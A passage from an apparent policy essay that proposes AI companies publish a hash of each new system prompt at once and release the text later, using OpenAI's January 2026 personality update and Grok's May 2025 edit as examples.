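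A company could meet many of these objections by publishing a hash at once and the text later. For the personality update of 22 January 2026, for example, OpenAI could have logged the new prompt's hash that day and released the text 90 days later, on 22 April. By then it had introduced GPT-5.3 Instant, so the old prompt would have been of little use to attackers or competitors. Anyone could have hashed the released text and checked that OpenAI had not edited it. If OpenAI had released nothing, everyone could have seen that the text was overdue.

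Users who extracted the prompt in January could have checked their copy against the hash immediately, defeating the purpose of the delay, unless OpenAI had added a random string before hashing. But prompts leak so easily that OpenAI would lose little by leaving the string out, and leaks would be far more useful to the public. OpenAI might never publish the contents of its filters and classifiers, in which case a hash would show only when it had replaced them.

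Delaying publication also removes the main advantage of a readable log in an emergency such as the South Africa edit of May 2025, which Grok followed for only a few hours. The public would still have had the edit's wording afterwards.
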